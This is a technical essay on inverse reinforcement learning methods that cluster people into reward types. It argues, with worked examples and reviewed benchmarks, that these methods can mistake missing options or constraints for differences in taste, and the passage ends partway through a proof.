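# Reward types or missing options: how clustering people in inverse reinforcement learning can mistake constraints for tastes

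## Learning what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that uses records of what people did to estimate what they wanted. Some of its methods also sort people into hidden groups and estimate a separate set of wants for each group.

Two people leave school and never apply to college. One has no patience for lectures and likes the job she has, while the other wants to go but can't pay. A data set of college applications contains nothing from either of them, so a learner (the program that estimates what people want) can't tell them apart from that data alone. If it can explain behaviour only by what people want, it will conclude that neither wants to go, which is wrong about the second person.

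Both kinds of people are common. Pew Research Center's *What's behind the growing gap between men and women in college completion?* (2021) covers US adults who had no bachelor's degree and were not enrolled in school. Of these, 42% said that not being able to afford college was a major reason, 36% had needed to work to support their family, and 29% said that they just didn't want a degree. People gave these reasons afterwards, and the reasons are for not finishing a degree, which is broader than never applying. Lumina Foundation and Gallup's *The State of Higher Education 2026* (2026) is closer to the case of the two school leavers. Among 3,000 adults aged 18 to 59 who had never enrolled in any degree or certificate programme after high school, 43% had considered one in the past two years. Considering a certificate is much weaker than longing for a degree, but the figure suggests that never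 having enrolled is a poor measure of lack of interest.

### From behaviour to reward

The usual model of a person who makes a series of choices is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, which are the situations the person can be in. For a school leaver, a state might record age, grades, savings and any offers in hand. It also has a set of actions, such as applying to a college or taking a job. A transition function $p(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of future rewards. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward ten years away counts for about 60% of the same reward today. The reward function $r(s,a)$ is a number for how much the person values taking action $a$ in state $s$.

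Researchers often build the reward function from features, which are measurable aspects of a situation and an action, and give each feature a weight:

$$r(s,a) = \sum_{j} w_j\,\phi_j(s,a)$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the feature numbered $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight. The first feature, $\phi_1$, might be this year's income, and the second, $\phi_2$, the hours spent in a classroom. A negative $w_2$ then describes someone who dislikes school. People also look ahead, so what drives a choice is the value of an action, meaning its reward now plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

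$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

$V(s')$ is the total discounted reward the person can expect from state $s'$ onwards. The second term matters for choices like college, where most of the cost comes early and most of the benefit comes late.

Reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from observed behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the task as finding the reward function that best explains a set of trajectories, given every other part of the decision process. Each trajectory is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions that a person, called the demonstrator, took in them. Under this definition, the list of actions is an input, and the learner does not estimate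 it.

Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the example of a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers and wants to find the preferences that would explain their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps routing system whose builders fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of its route recommendations by 16 to 24%.

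Real people are not perfectly consistent, so the learner needs a rule that turns values into probabilities. The standard one is the softmax choice rule, under which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value to the chooser:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a' \in A(s)} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a')\big)}$$

$A(s)$ is the set of actions open to the person in state $s$. The number $\beta$ sets how closely behaviour follows value. When $\beta$ is zero, every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1. Suppose that $\beta$ is 1 and a school leaver can either apply or not. She applies with a probability of about 5% if applying is worth 3 less to her than not applying, and about 95% if it is worth 3 more.

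Economists and machine learning researchers reached this formula from different assumptions. Economists assume that people always pick the best option, but that their choices look random because the researcher can't see everything they care about. Machine learning researchers assume that people get a bonus for keeping their behaviour random. Kang proves that the two versions give identical behaviour once they are on the same scale, so no amount of choice data can distinguish them.

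Choice data leave the rewards themselves partly open too. Taking logarithms of the softmax rule gives

$$\log \frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(a' \mid s)} = \beta\,\big[Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')\big]$$

so behaviour shows how far apart two options are in value and never how good either one is. As Rawat and Rust explain, a whole family of reward functions produces exactly the same choices, and researchers have to add an assumption to pick one, for instance that they know the reward of one particular action in every state. This ambiguity is there even when the learner has everybody's options right.

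### Several kinds of people in one data set

All of this concerns a single demonstrator, but most data sets have many. For example, half the people in a town might take a night class in 19 terms out of 20, and the other half in one term out of 20. A learner that fits one reward function to the whole town has to match an attendance rate of 50%. Under the softmax rule, the fitted rewards for taking the class and staying at home are then equal. This implies that each person has a 50% chance of attending each term, which is true of nobody in the town.

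Instead of a single reward function, a mixture model assumes several hidden types, each with its own reward function and share of the population. Each trajectory comes from one type, but the data don't record which, so the learner has to estimate the reward functions, the shares and each trajectory's likely type together. Two types are enough for the night-class town. With $\beta$ at 1, the class is worth about 2.9 more than staying at home to one type and about 2.9 less to the other. For a person who attended nineteen terms out of twenty, the two-type model makes the record about ten thousand times as probable as the pooled model does.

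Each hidden group in such a model is a reward type. Arora and Doshi motivate the idea with drivers, whose styles differ too much for one reward function to cover. They point out that matching trajectories to reward functions is hard, and harder when the number of types is unknown. Some clustering algorithms take that number as given, and others infer it from the data.

The two-type model correctly identifies two patterns of attendance in the town, but they may not reflect different tastes. The people who come one term in twenty may work evening shifts. In the clustering methods that Arora and Doshi review, only the reward function varies between clusters, so a difference in shifts would appear as a difference in how much people like night classes.

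### What was open to whom

The social theorist Elster (1989), in *Desires and Opportunities*, pictures any action as what remains after two filters. The first filter consists of physical, economic, legal and psychological constraints, and it cuts everything a person might conceivably do down to what they can do. The second, which is usually choice, picks one action from what is left. The set between the two filters is the feasible set: the actions actually open to a demonstrator in a given situation. (Economists mostly call it the choice set, and some of them use "feasible set" for the full menu that exists before the first filter.)

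In the softmax rule, the feasible set is $A(s)$, the list of actions under the summation sign, which the researcher has to specify. Arora and Doshi, like Kang, define the decision process with a single list for all states. Rawat and Rust let the list depend on the state, which is better but helps only if the recorded state includes whatever made an option unavailable. If the data leave out savings, the two school leavers are in the same recorded state and get the same list.

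The correct list for the second one has a single entry, which is not to apply. The softmax rule gives that entry a probability of 1 whatever his rewards are, so we learn nothing about what he wants by watching him. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, treat this as one end of a range. At the other end, a person has the full menu, so their choice shows that they prefer that option to everything else on it. In between, a choice depends on both the person's preferences and their menu.

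Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity*, show that when a researcher mistakenly adds options to people's choice sets, softmax estimates of their preferences generally do not converge on their true preferences, however large the sample. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, found that ignoring hidden differences in choice sets can also bias estimates of real households' preferences for breakfast cereal.

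An option can be missing for four different reasons, and they don't all belong in the same part of the model.

The clearest case is an option that is physically impossible or forbidden by law. A commuter can't take a train that isn't running, and Barseghyan and colleagues mention that travel data can fail to record that a mode of transport was unavailable on the day. An impossible action should be deleted from $A(s)$. Many prohibitions are less absolute. If the penalty for breaking a rule is a fine, the action stays in $A(s)$ and has a price.

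A tuition fee is a cost that a family with savings can weigh against the benefits of applying, but it rules out applying for a family that could never save or borrow enough to pay it. A learner that has data on the fee but not on the family's means cannot distinguish the two cases. Barseghyan and colleagues allow for both in their study of car insurance, where a tight budget may make some households disregard policies with a low deductible (the part of a claim that the customer pays), while a lack of ready cash may make others disregard policies with a high one.

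People also can't choose options they don't know about. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all he notices. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes he saw both will infer that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The merits of a packet he never noticed can't sway him at all when he chooses. But whether people know about an option depends partly on how much time and effort it takes to find out what exists. In the Pew Research Center survey, 20% said a major reason was that they just didn't consider a four-year degree. That answer could come both from people who had no interest in college and from people for whom it had never come up as something that people like them do.

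Elster (2015), in *Constraints*, distinguishes opportunities, which lie outside the person, from abilities, which lie inside. Someone who owns a horse but cannot ride is no better placed than a rider without a horse. But lack of skill is awkward to model in a Markov decision process, because it often leaves the list of actions unchanged and alters the transition function instead. Anybody can fill in an application form, for example, but an applicant with weak grades will probably be rejected. Lack of skill therefore mostly lowers the chance of success or means that the person must put effort into training, and it rules an option out only when the chance of success is zero. A learner that uses one transition function for everybody can go wrong even if its list of actions is correct.

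Costs are hard to distinguish from dislikes because both lower $Q(s,a)$. The school leaver for whom applying was worth 3 less than not applying had a 5% chance of applying, whether the difference came from boredom in lectures or the strain of paying fees. Deleting an option is the extreme case, because the probability of an action approaches zero as its value falls, and deletion sets it to zero.

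### Taste groups and constraint groups

People may behave alike because they want the same things, which makes them a taste group, or because they have the same feasible set, which makes them a constraint group. Members of a constraint group may want quite different things, and some may want exactly what members of a taste group have.

Many people will fit neither of these pure cases. The reasons in the Pew Research Center survey add up to well over 100%, so many respondents gave more than one. Elster argues that an action usually requires desire, opportunity and ability, so the lack of any one can explain why it didn't happen. Someone who can't afford college and also wouldn't enjoy it has two reasons for not going, each sufficient by itself, so removing the fee wouldn't change their decision. A third case is the adaptive preference, in which a lack of options changes what a person wants,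 as when someone who could never have paid for college gradually stops wanting to go.

Researchers interpret the reward types that a clustering algorithm returns as differences in what people want. When do people in the same reward type share tastes, when do they only share constraints, and what evidence would distinguish the two cases?

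## How the clustering algorithms form reward types

To fit a mixture model, researchers must group the trajectories and find a reward function for each group, knowing neither at the start. If they had the groups, they could fit the reward functions by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, but to form the groups they need to know which reward function best explains each trajectory. Researchers have two standard ways around this problem. Expectation-maximization (EM), a general method for fitting models with hidden labels, requires them to fix the number of reward types beforehand, while a Dirichlet process mixture infers the number from the data.

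Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, were the first to use EM for this purpose. One application they had in mind was a surveillance system that might watch people in a train station and class them as "normal" or "threatening" by what they seem to be trying to do. Travellers buy tickets and go to their trains, while people who have come to meet someone stand and wait. Nobody labels such recordings with each person's goal, so the algorithm has to infer the goals by clustering.

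### Expectation-maximization

The researcher chooses the number of types, $K$. The algorithm then gives each type $k$ a share of the population, $\rho_k$, and a reward function, $r_k$, with random starting values. The values are random because types that started out identical would explain every trajectory equally well and stay identical.

Next comes the expectation step, or E step. For each trajectory $\tau_i$ and each type $k$, the algorithm calculates the type's responsibility, which is the model's current probability that the trajectory belongs to that type:

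$$u_{ik} = \frac{\rho_k \prod_{(s,a)\in\tau_i} P_k(a \mid s)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} \rho_l \prod_{(s,a)\in\tau_i} P_l(a \mid s)}$$

Here $P_k(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ under the softmax choice rule when the reward function is $r_k$. The numerator is the type's share times the product of the probabilities of the trajectory's actions. The denominator is the sum of this quantity over all types, which makes the responsibilities for each trajectory add up to 1.

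The transition probabilities don't appear in this formula because they are the same for all types. They would be a factor in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so they cancel. The available actions, $A(s)$, are also the same for all types. So only the shares and the reward functions can make one type more responsible for a trajectory than another.

The maximization step, or M step, updates the shares and the reward functions:

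$$\rho_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_{ik} \qquad\qquad r_k = \arg\max_{r} \sum_{i=1}^{N} u_{ik} \sum_{(s,a)\in\tau_i} \log P_r(a \mid s)$$

A type's new share is its average responsibility over the $N$ trajectories. Its new reward function makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, with each trajectory weighted by its responsibility, so a trajectory with a responsibility of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with 0.1. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues search for this function by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the feature weights slightly to make the recorded actions more probable. The new reward functions change the responsibilities, so the algorithm returns to the E step and alternates between the two steps for a set number of rounds.

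In the night-class town, half the people nearly always attend and the other half hardly ever do. Suppose the random start gives the two types equal shares and makes attending worth 0.4 more than staying at home to type 1 and 0.4 less to type 2. With $\beta$ at 1, type 1 attends about 60% of the time and type 2 about 40%. A record of nineteen attendances and one absence is then more than 1,300 times as probable under type 1, so type 1's responsibility for it is above 99.9%. The first M step therefore fits type 1 almost entirely to the people who nearly always attend, and raises its value for attending from 0.4 to 2.9, which is already close to the final estimate.

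That 99.9% comes from the length of the record. With the same starting values but one term of data instead of twenty, the responsibility for a person who attended would be only 60%. With enough data, nearly every responsibility ends up close to 0 or 1. These values reflect confidence about which pattern of behaviour a record matches, so someone who works evening shifts gets the same 99.9% as someone who finds the classes dull. They are easy to mistake for confidence about what people want.

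EM can also converge on the wrong types. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, simulated a grid with lanes of different surfaces, such as water, dirt and grass, and three kinds of agent that each preferred a different surface. They ran EM on 100 random versions of the grid, starting either at random or from a rough preliminary grouping of the trajectories. Both starts fit new trajectories almost equally well (20.1 for the random start and 19.7 for the preliminary grouping, where lower is better). But the grouping error, where 0 is perfect, was 0.13 with the random start and 0.03 with the preliminary grouping. So two sets of reward types can predict behaviour about equally well even though one puts many more people in the wrong group. With real people, nobody knows the true groups, so a researcher can check only the fit.

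### The puddle grid and the highway

Before clustering anything, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues fitted a reward function to one path across a grid of 25 squares, with a start, a goal and some puddles in between. The path was one of many shortest paths to the goal, and it missed every puddle. Someone who didn't mind getting wet could have taken it by chance, but the fitted reward function gave puddles a lower reward than dry ground because that made the recorded path more probable.

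The fitting step makes the recorded actions more probable, which makes the other actions on the list less probable, and it can do this only by adjusting the reward function. It would therefore infer the same dislike of puddles for a walker who was unable to cross water.

The clustering test used 12 trajectories on a similar grid, five from a walker who always avoided the puddles and seven from a walker who ignored them. The researchers deliberately set $K$ too high, at 5. After ten rounds, EM had produced two distinct policies (rules that give the probability of each action in each state) and three copies. It assigned the clear-cut paths to the right walker and divided the ambiguous ones between types. After the first round, for example, it gave one path that either walker might have taken a 0.3 probability of belonging to the avoider. The spare types did no harm here, but the researchers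 matched types to walkers by hand and knew there were two walkers to find.

The highway task was harder. A car drives at constant speed along a simulated three-lane road with a strip of rough ground on each side, and the driver can move left, move right or stay in lane. One human volunteer imitated four drivers:

| Driver | Other cars | Rough ground |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | avoids them | avoids it |
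| Student | avoids them | doesn't mind it |
| Demolition | hits every one | avoids it |
| Nasty | hits every one | doesn't mind it |

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues clustered these recordings with $K$ set to 6. They then tested how well a program could drive by the Student's standards after watching between ten seconds and two minutes of a new recording of the Student. Using the clusters worked much better than learning from the new recording alone or pooling all the recordings as if they came from one driver. The practical case for reward types is that when we know little about someone, we can learn a good deal about them from people who resemble them, provided the resemblance is of the right kind.

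### Assigning a new person to a type

The rule for a new person has two parts. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the person belongs to each type, using the same formula as the E step, with the fitted shares as the starting probabilities. The system then averages the types' reward functions, weighting each by its probability, and plans as if the average were the person's own reward function:

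$$\bar r(s,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(k \mid \tau_{\text{new}})\; r_k(s,a)$$

Averaging is right if the aim is to maximise expected reward. The total reward from a course of action is a sum of rewards over states and actions. Its expected value over the types is therefore the same sum with $\bar r$ in place of the individual reward functions, so the course of action that does best under $\bar r$ also does best in expectation.

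Suppose someone moves to the night-class town and our only data on her is one term, in which she stayed at home. Each type has a share of one half, so the probability that she belongs to the type that rarely attends is 95%. The two types' values for the class are 2.9 and −2.9, and their weighted average is about −2.6. A system that uses this average to plan her evenings will leave out the class after one missed term.

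The average also assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same to every type, which nothing in the data establishes. The model fixes the unit by giving all types the same $\beta$, so people who behave more consistently get larger fitted rewards, and their type has more influence on the average. A type whose members never take an option can get a very large negative reward for it, because a more negative reward always fits slightly better.

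A more basic limitation is that EM has no category for a person unlike anyone in the original data. The probabilities of belonging to each existing type must add up to 1, so a newcomer who matches none of them is still assigned to the type that fits least badly.

### Letting the data set the number of types

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) removed the need to choose $K$. It used a Dirichlet process mixture, which allows for an unlimited number of types, though any finite data set occupies only a few of them.

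The model rests on a prior, meaning a probability that it assigns before taking a person's behaviour into account. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive it from an ordinary mixture with $K$ types. They give the unknown shares a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of numbers that add up to 1, and average over all the values that the shares could take. If $n_k$ of the other $N-1$ trajectories are already in type $k$, the probability that the remaining trajectory joins them is

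$$\frac{n_k + \alpha/K}{N - 1 + \alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that the researcher chooses. As $K$ grows without limit, $\alpha/K$ shrinks to nothing. The probabilities of joining the occupied types then add up to slightly less than 1, and what is left over is the probability of opening a new type:

$$P(\text{join type } k) = \frac{n_k}{N-1+\alpha} \qquad\qquad P(\text{open a new type}) = \frac{\alpha}{N-1+\alpha}$$

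Statisticians call this the Chinese restaurant process, because it resembles customers who usually sit at a busy table and occasionally start a new one. If 20 people are already in groups of 12 and 8 and $\alpha$ is 1, the next person has a 57% chance of joining the larger group, a 38% chance of joining the smaller and a 5% chance of starting a new type. These are prior probabilities, which don't yet take the person's own behaviour into account. A long record of behaviour easily outweighs the prior, but someone with a short or ambiguous record tends to join the largest group that roughly fits.

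The number of types therefore depends partly on the data and partly on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 1, the expected number of types under the prior alone is about five for 100 trajectories and about ten for 10,000. Bighashdel and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on simulated data with three true types and 16 trajectories from each. Values between 0.5 and 1 worked best. Smaller values produced fewer types, larger values produced more, and both made the fitted reward functions worse. Researchers working with real data have no true number of types to tune $\alpha$ against.

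Nobody can calculate the best grouping directly, because even a few dozen people can be grouped in far too many ways to check. Choi and Kim instead use Metropolis-Hastings sampling, which repeatedly proposes a random change to the current solution and either accepts or rejects it. The acceptance probability is set so that, in the long run, the algorithm visits each solution in proportion to its probability given the data. Their version alternates between two kinds of change.

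One kind moves a trajectory to another type. The algorithm draws a proposed type from the join-or-open prior, and if the proposal is a new type, it also draws a reward function for it at random. It then accepts the move with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{P(\tau_i \mid r_{\text{proposed}})}{P(\tau_i \mid r_{\text{current}})}\right\}$$

A trajectory always moves if the proposed reward function makes it twice as probable as the current one does, and moves half the time if the proposed function makes it half as probable. Most new types fail at this step because a reward function drawn at random rarely explains anyone's behaviour well.

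The other kind of change adjusts a type's reward function:

$$r_k^{*} = r_k + \frac{\delta^2}{2}\,\nabla \log f(r_k) + \delta\,\varepsilon$$

Here $f(r_k)$ is the prior probability of the reward function multiplied by the probability it gives to the trajectories now in type $k$. The gradient term pushes the proposal towards reward functions that fit better, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $\delta$ sets the step size. The algorithm accepts or rejects the proposal by comparing $f$ before and after the step, and corrects for the gradient making some steps more likely than their reverse. Because it takes one step at a time, it avoids the full reward fitting that EM does for every type in every M step, and it converged much faster in Choi and Kim's tests.

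Many repetitions produce a large collection of plausible groupings. In principle, a researcher can count how often two people fall in the same group, which is more informative than a single best grouping.

The Dirichlet process mixture also handles a newcomer who fits no group. Alongside the existing types, it considers a new reward function $\hat r$, fitted to the newcomer's record alone, and assigns the weights

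$$\text{type } k:\ \ n_k\,P(\tau_{\text{new}} \mid r_k) \qquad\qquad \text{new type}:\ \ \alpha\,P(\tau_{\text{new}} \mid \hat r)$$

Choi and Kim's estimate is the weighted average of these reward functions over all the sampled groupings. Suppose the night-class town has 50 people of each type, $\alpha$ is 1, and a newcomer attends 14 of 20 terms. The EM rule assigns the newcomer to the keen type with near certainty, because the only other type fits far worse, and predicts 95% attendance from then on. In the Dirichlet process mixture, the new reward function gets more than ten times the weight of the keen type, so the prediction stays close to the newcomer's observed 70%.

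A person who is unlike everyone else gets a reward function of their own. Because the model's types differ only in their reward functions, it represents whatever makes that person unusual as an unusual set of wants.

### Highway drivers and Mario players

Choi and Kim compared the two methods on another simulated highway, with three drivers. Two liked to drive fast without hitting anyone, one in the left lane and the other in the right. The third liked to drive slowly and hit other cars. Each driver supplied three short trajectories. To score a fitted reward function, Choi and Kim worked out the best behaviour under it. They then measured how much less value that behaviour has than the best possible driving, judging both by the driver's true reward function. They averaged the results over ten data sets.

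| Method | Value lost, recorded drivers | Agreement with true groups (1 = perfect) | Types found | Value lost, new trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fit for every trajectory | 0.52 | – | – | 0.41 |
| EM, up to 3 types | 4.53 | 0.74 | 2.2 | 4.14 |
| EM, up to 6 types | 0.89 | 0.96 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process mixture, uniform prior | 0.35 | 0.97 | 3.3 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet process mixture, normal prior | 0.36 | 0.99 | 3.1 | 0.30 |

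EM with the correct number of types gave the worst result. It often got stuck with two drivers merged into one type, whose reward function suited neither. This was far worse than not grouping the drivers at all. Grouping people who want different things can do more damage than ignoring what they have in common, which is a good reason to prefer a method that can add types when needed.

Their other test used the video game *Mario Bros*, with four players who contributed three trajectories each. The expert collected coins and killed enemies. The coin collector liked coins but avoided killing, and the enemy killer did the opposite. The fourth player, nicknamed Speedy Gonzales, avoided both and ran for the end of the level. The Dirichlet process mixture found five types. It grouped one of the coin collector's trajectories with the expert's and split the enemy killer's between two types, but otherwise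 separated the players. EM mixed the players together much more, even after 100 restarts.

The fitted rewards look sensible. The expert's type has a reward of 1.00 for killing an enemy and 1.00 for a coin. The coin collector's type has −0.81 for killing an enemy and 1.00 for a coin, and Speedy Gonzales's has −1.00 for both.

But Choi and Kim describe the expert by ability, as good at collecting coins and killing enemies, while they describe the other players by what they like and avoid. A player who would love to kill enemies but keeps dying will learn to stay away from them, and a beginner who can't reach the coins may well give up and run for the exit. The model could give either player the same negative rewards as someone who dislikes the activity. Choi and Kim's description doesn't rule out that the players were equally skilled and simply followed instructions, but the model could not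 have represented a difference in skill.

### Red, blue and black

In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) rebuilt Choi and Kim's method and tested it on ObjectWorld, a grid of 100 squares scattered with coloured objects. They scored the groupings by the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often the true and recovered groupings agree on whether a pair of trajectories belongs together, counted over all pairs. Agreement is rescaled so that random grouping scores 0 on average and a perfect match scores 1.

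With two types of agent, red-lovers who disliked blue and blue-lovers who disliked red, the method scored 1.000 after 500 sweeps (a sweep is one pass over all the trajectories and types). A separate run with the same settings, stopped after 300 sweeps, scored 0.458 and found three types, one more than actually existed.

The clustering sorted the agents perfectly but did not get their rewards right. Katupilla and Lakshminath write that the weights on red and blue came out accurately, but the average distance they report between the true and recovered weights, after scaling both to length 1, is 1.355. Two unrelated sets of weights would be about 1.41 apart. A baseline that fitted one reward function to all the agents did slightly better than the clustering, at 1.194.

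When Katupilla and Lakshminath added a third type, black-lovers, the index fell to 0.58, and no value of $\alpha$ they tried improved it. This was because the grid contained no blue objects, so the blue-lovers had nothing to walk towards and could only avoid red, which often looked like the black-lovers' behaviour. Katupilla and Lakshminath then generated 20 more grids and found one with all three colours. The index on that grid was 0.48, because blue covered more than half of the squares and the paths of blue-lovers and black-lovers still overlapped. They conclude that recovery depends on whether different rewards lead to visibly different behaviour in the particular environment.

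The grid without blue is an accidental example of a missing option. The blue-lovers wanted blue, but their trajectories showed no sign of it. Because blue was missing for every agent, its absence could hide a real difference in what agents wanted, but it couldn't split agents who wanted the same thing into different clusters.

### Real records

With real people, there is no true grouping to compare against. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, applied EM to university students using an online tutor for probability. Before each problem, a student chose whether to solve it alone, solve it jointly with the tutor or read a worked solution. Islam kept the logs of the 53 students, out of 128, who had moved up the class ranking between the first and last tests or stayed in the top third. EM sorted them into groups of 25, 13, 11 and 4.

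Islam judged the groups by how well they predicted choices that weren't used to fit the models. The model with several groups predicted 79.5% of these correctly, compared with 73.7% for the model with one group. When he fitted the models to 24 students from one year and tested them on 29 from the next, the figures were 74.5% and 66.9%. The four groups did not differ significantly in final test scores, learning gains or time spent.

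Islam concludes that the students had different reward functions. The predictions support a narrower claim, that the students had different habits of choice, which were stable enough to help predict what the following year's class did. His M step fits a policy to each group directly, which allows it to use 142 measurements of a student's progress. It outputs policies without explicit reward functions, so describing the groups as differing in reward is an interpretation.

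Every student had all three options on screen, but a student who has to leave for work in half an hour may choose the worked solution because it is quicker. The 142 measurements include the time students spent in the tutor, but not how much time they had available. Islam also collected no demographic data, so nobody can check whether the groups correspond to circumstances like these.

Snoswell and colleagues fitted three reward types to GPS records of taxi trips in Porto, on a map with almost 300,000 road segments. Some 85 to 90% of drivers seemed to prefer roads with higher speed limits, and most favoured the northern and western suburbs, possibly because a large ring road runs through them. The remaining types preferred eastern suburbs or smaller roads. Snoswell and colleagues also mention that passengers may ask for the cheapest or quickest route. A driver given such a request isn't free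 to take any road on the map, so the fitted reward function may reflect the passenger's preference rather than the driver's.

Some newer methods let the type change partway through a trajectory. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) calculates a separate responsibility for every step, using a small neural network that tracks what has happened so far. The paper applies this method to ten thirsty mice that had spent seven hours in a labyrinth, and finds three modes, which it names water-seeking, homing and exploring. The labyrinth had one water port, which gave a drink at most once every 90 seconds. A mouse that drinks and then wanders off may have had enough for now, or it may still be thirsty but unable to get another drink yet. The reward functions depend on where the mouse is and which way it goes, and the recorded state doesn't include whether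 water is available, so the model can represent either case only as a switch to a reward function that values water less.

### What the benchmarks can show

The researchers built every true group in these tests as a taste group, with the possible exception of the Mario players. In the puddle grid, both walkers could make the same moves on the same squares. One volunteer played all four drivers in the first highway data set, so the four styles shared a car, a road and a level of skill. Choi and Kim's three highway drivers had the same lanes and speeds to choose from. The agents in ObjectWorld and in Snoswell and colleagues' grid differed only in their rewards, and Bighashdel and colleagues made six types by shuffling the values +5, 0 and −10 among three kinds of square.

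Recovering such groups shows that an algorithm can separate people who want different things if nothing else about them differs. The comparisons between EM and the Dirichlet process mixture are informative about that ability, but the tests don't show how the algorithms perform when the causes are mixed. They can't show how often an algorithm forms a reward type whose members want the same things as everyone else, just as trying out a medical test only on patients who have the disease can't show how often it gives a false alarm.

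There is evidence that false alarms can happen. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, group trajectories by similarity of movement, then fit a reward function to each group. In one test, a simulated robot arm had six true reward functions, which depended only on how far the fingertip was from its target. The method found twelve groups, two for each reward function, because the arm could reach the target with its elbow bent in either direction. The reward function fitted to each group penalised the opposite elbow position, even though elbow position made no difference to the true reward.

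Mone and colleagues count the extra groups as a success because they reveal strategies that the original labels had missed. The groups are useful for controlling a robot arm, but they misrepresent the goals of the arm's movements. The true and fitted rewards were 0.71 apart, where 0 is a perfect match, and recombining the two groups for each target reduced this to 0.54. Mone and colleagues' method sorts by movement, so the result doesn't carry over directly to EM or the Dirichlet process mixture, which sort by how well a reward function explains each trajectory. Those methods could still make the same split if elbow position were among the reward features, because the split would make the recorded movements more probable.

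Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2018) combine EM with the join-or-open prior in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, and they come close to raising the problem. They remark that clusters may be a sign that the reward function is missing a feature, and that adding it might explain everyone's behaviour better. They consider only omitted features of the reward, but a researcher can just as easily leave out which options each person had.

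To measure the rate of false alarms, a researcher would need to simulate some people who want different things and others who want the same things but have different feasible sets, and count how many of the second group the algorithm splits into separate reward types. None of these benchmarks does this, although some other mixture models do let types differ in their constraints.

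## How a missing option becomes a reward type

A made-up town can show what a clustering algorithm would do with people who want the same things but have different options. Every year, each adult takes a local job, a distant job or a training course. Everyone values the local job at 1, the distant job at 2 and the course at 3. To keep the sums simple, $\beta$ is 1 and this year's choice has no effect on next year's. Half the people can take any of the three. The other half never finished school, so the college that runs the course won't admit them.

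| | Local job | Distant job | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to everyone | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Chosen by people with all three options | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| Chosen by people without access to the course | 27% | 73% | 0% |

These percentages come from the softmax rule. For someone with all three options, the course has a probability of $e^3/(e^1+e^2+e^3)$, or 67%. For someone without the course, the $e^3$ term drops out of the denominator, and the two jobs share all of the probability.

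Suppose a researcher gives a clustering algorithm ten years of choices from each person and lists all three options for everybody. People who really have all three options skip the course in about one year out of three, so the chance that such a person skips it ten years in a row is about 1.8 in 100,000. As in the night-class town, a single reward function for everybody would fit neither half, so both EM and the Dirichlet process mixture would tend to give the people without access their own reward type.

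That type's reward function is correct for the jobs. Its members take the distant job 2.7 times as often as the local one, like everybody else, so the fitted values of the jobs are again 1 apart. But nobody in the type ever takes the course, so the course's fitted reward keeps falling until something stops the fitting. If it stops at −3, a ten-year record without the course is about 54,000 times as probable under this type as under the other, and with equal shares the type's responsibility for that record is 99.998%. The model therefore assigns these people, with near certainty, to a type that dislikes the course, even though they value it more than anything else on the list.

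Such a group is a low-aspiration type, meaning a reward type that gives little or negative reward to options its members never took and may not have had. The type's predictions are nearly perfect while the college keeps its rule. If the college drops the rule, 67% of these people will take the course each year, but the model predicts that only 0.5% will.

More data makes the error worse. Suppose the learner starts with a normal prior on the course's reward, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and fixes the jobs' rewards at 1 and 2. Records from 50 people without access to the course then lower its estimate of the course's reward to about −2.85. Records from 5,000 such people lower it to −6.6, and the predicted uptake falls to about 1 in 7,500.

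### Why a bar looks like a dislike

The same thing happens in any environment that stays fixed. Suppose one group has reward function $r$ and its members lack the actions $B(s)$ in each state $s$. A second group can take every action and has the same rewards, except that actions in $B(s)$ have a reward of $-M$. As $M$ grows, the behaviour of the two groups becomes identical.

For a single choice, the proof is short. In the group with the dislike, an action $a$ outside $B(s)$ has the probability

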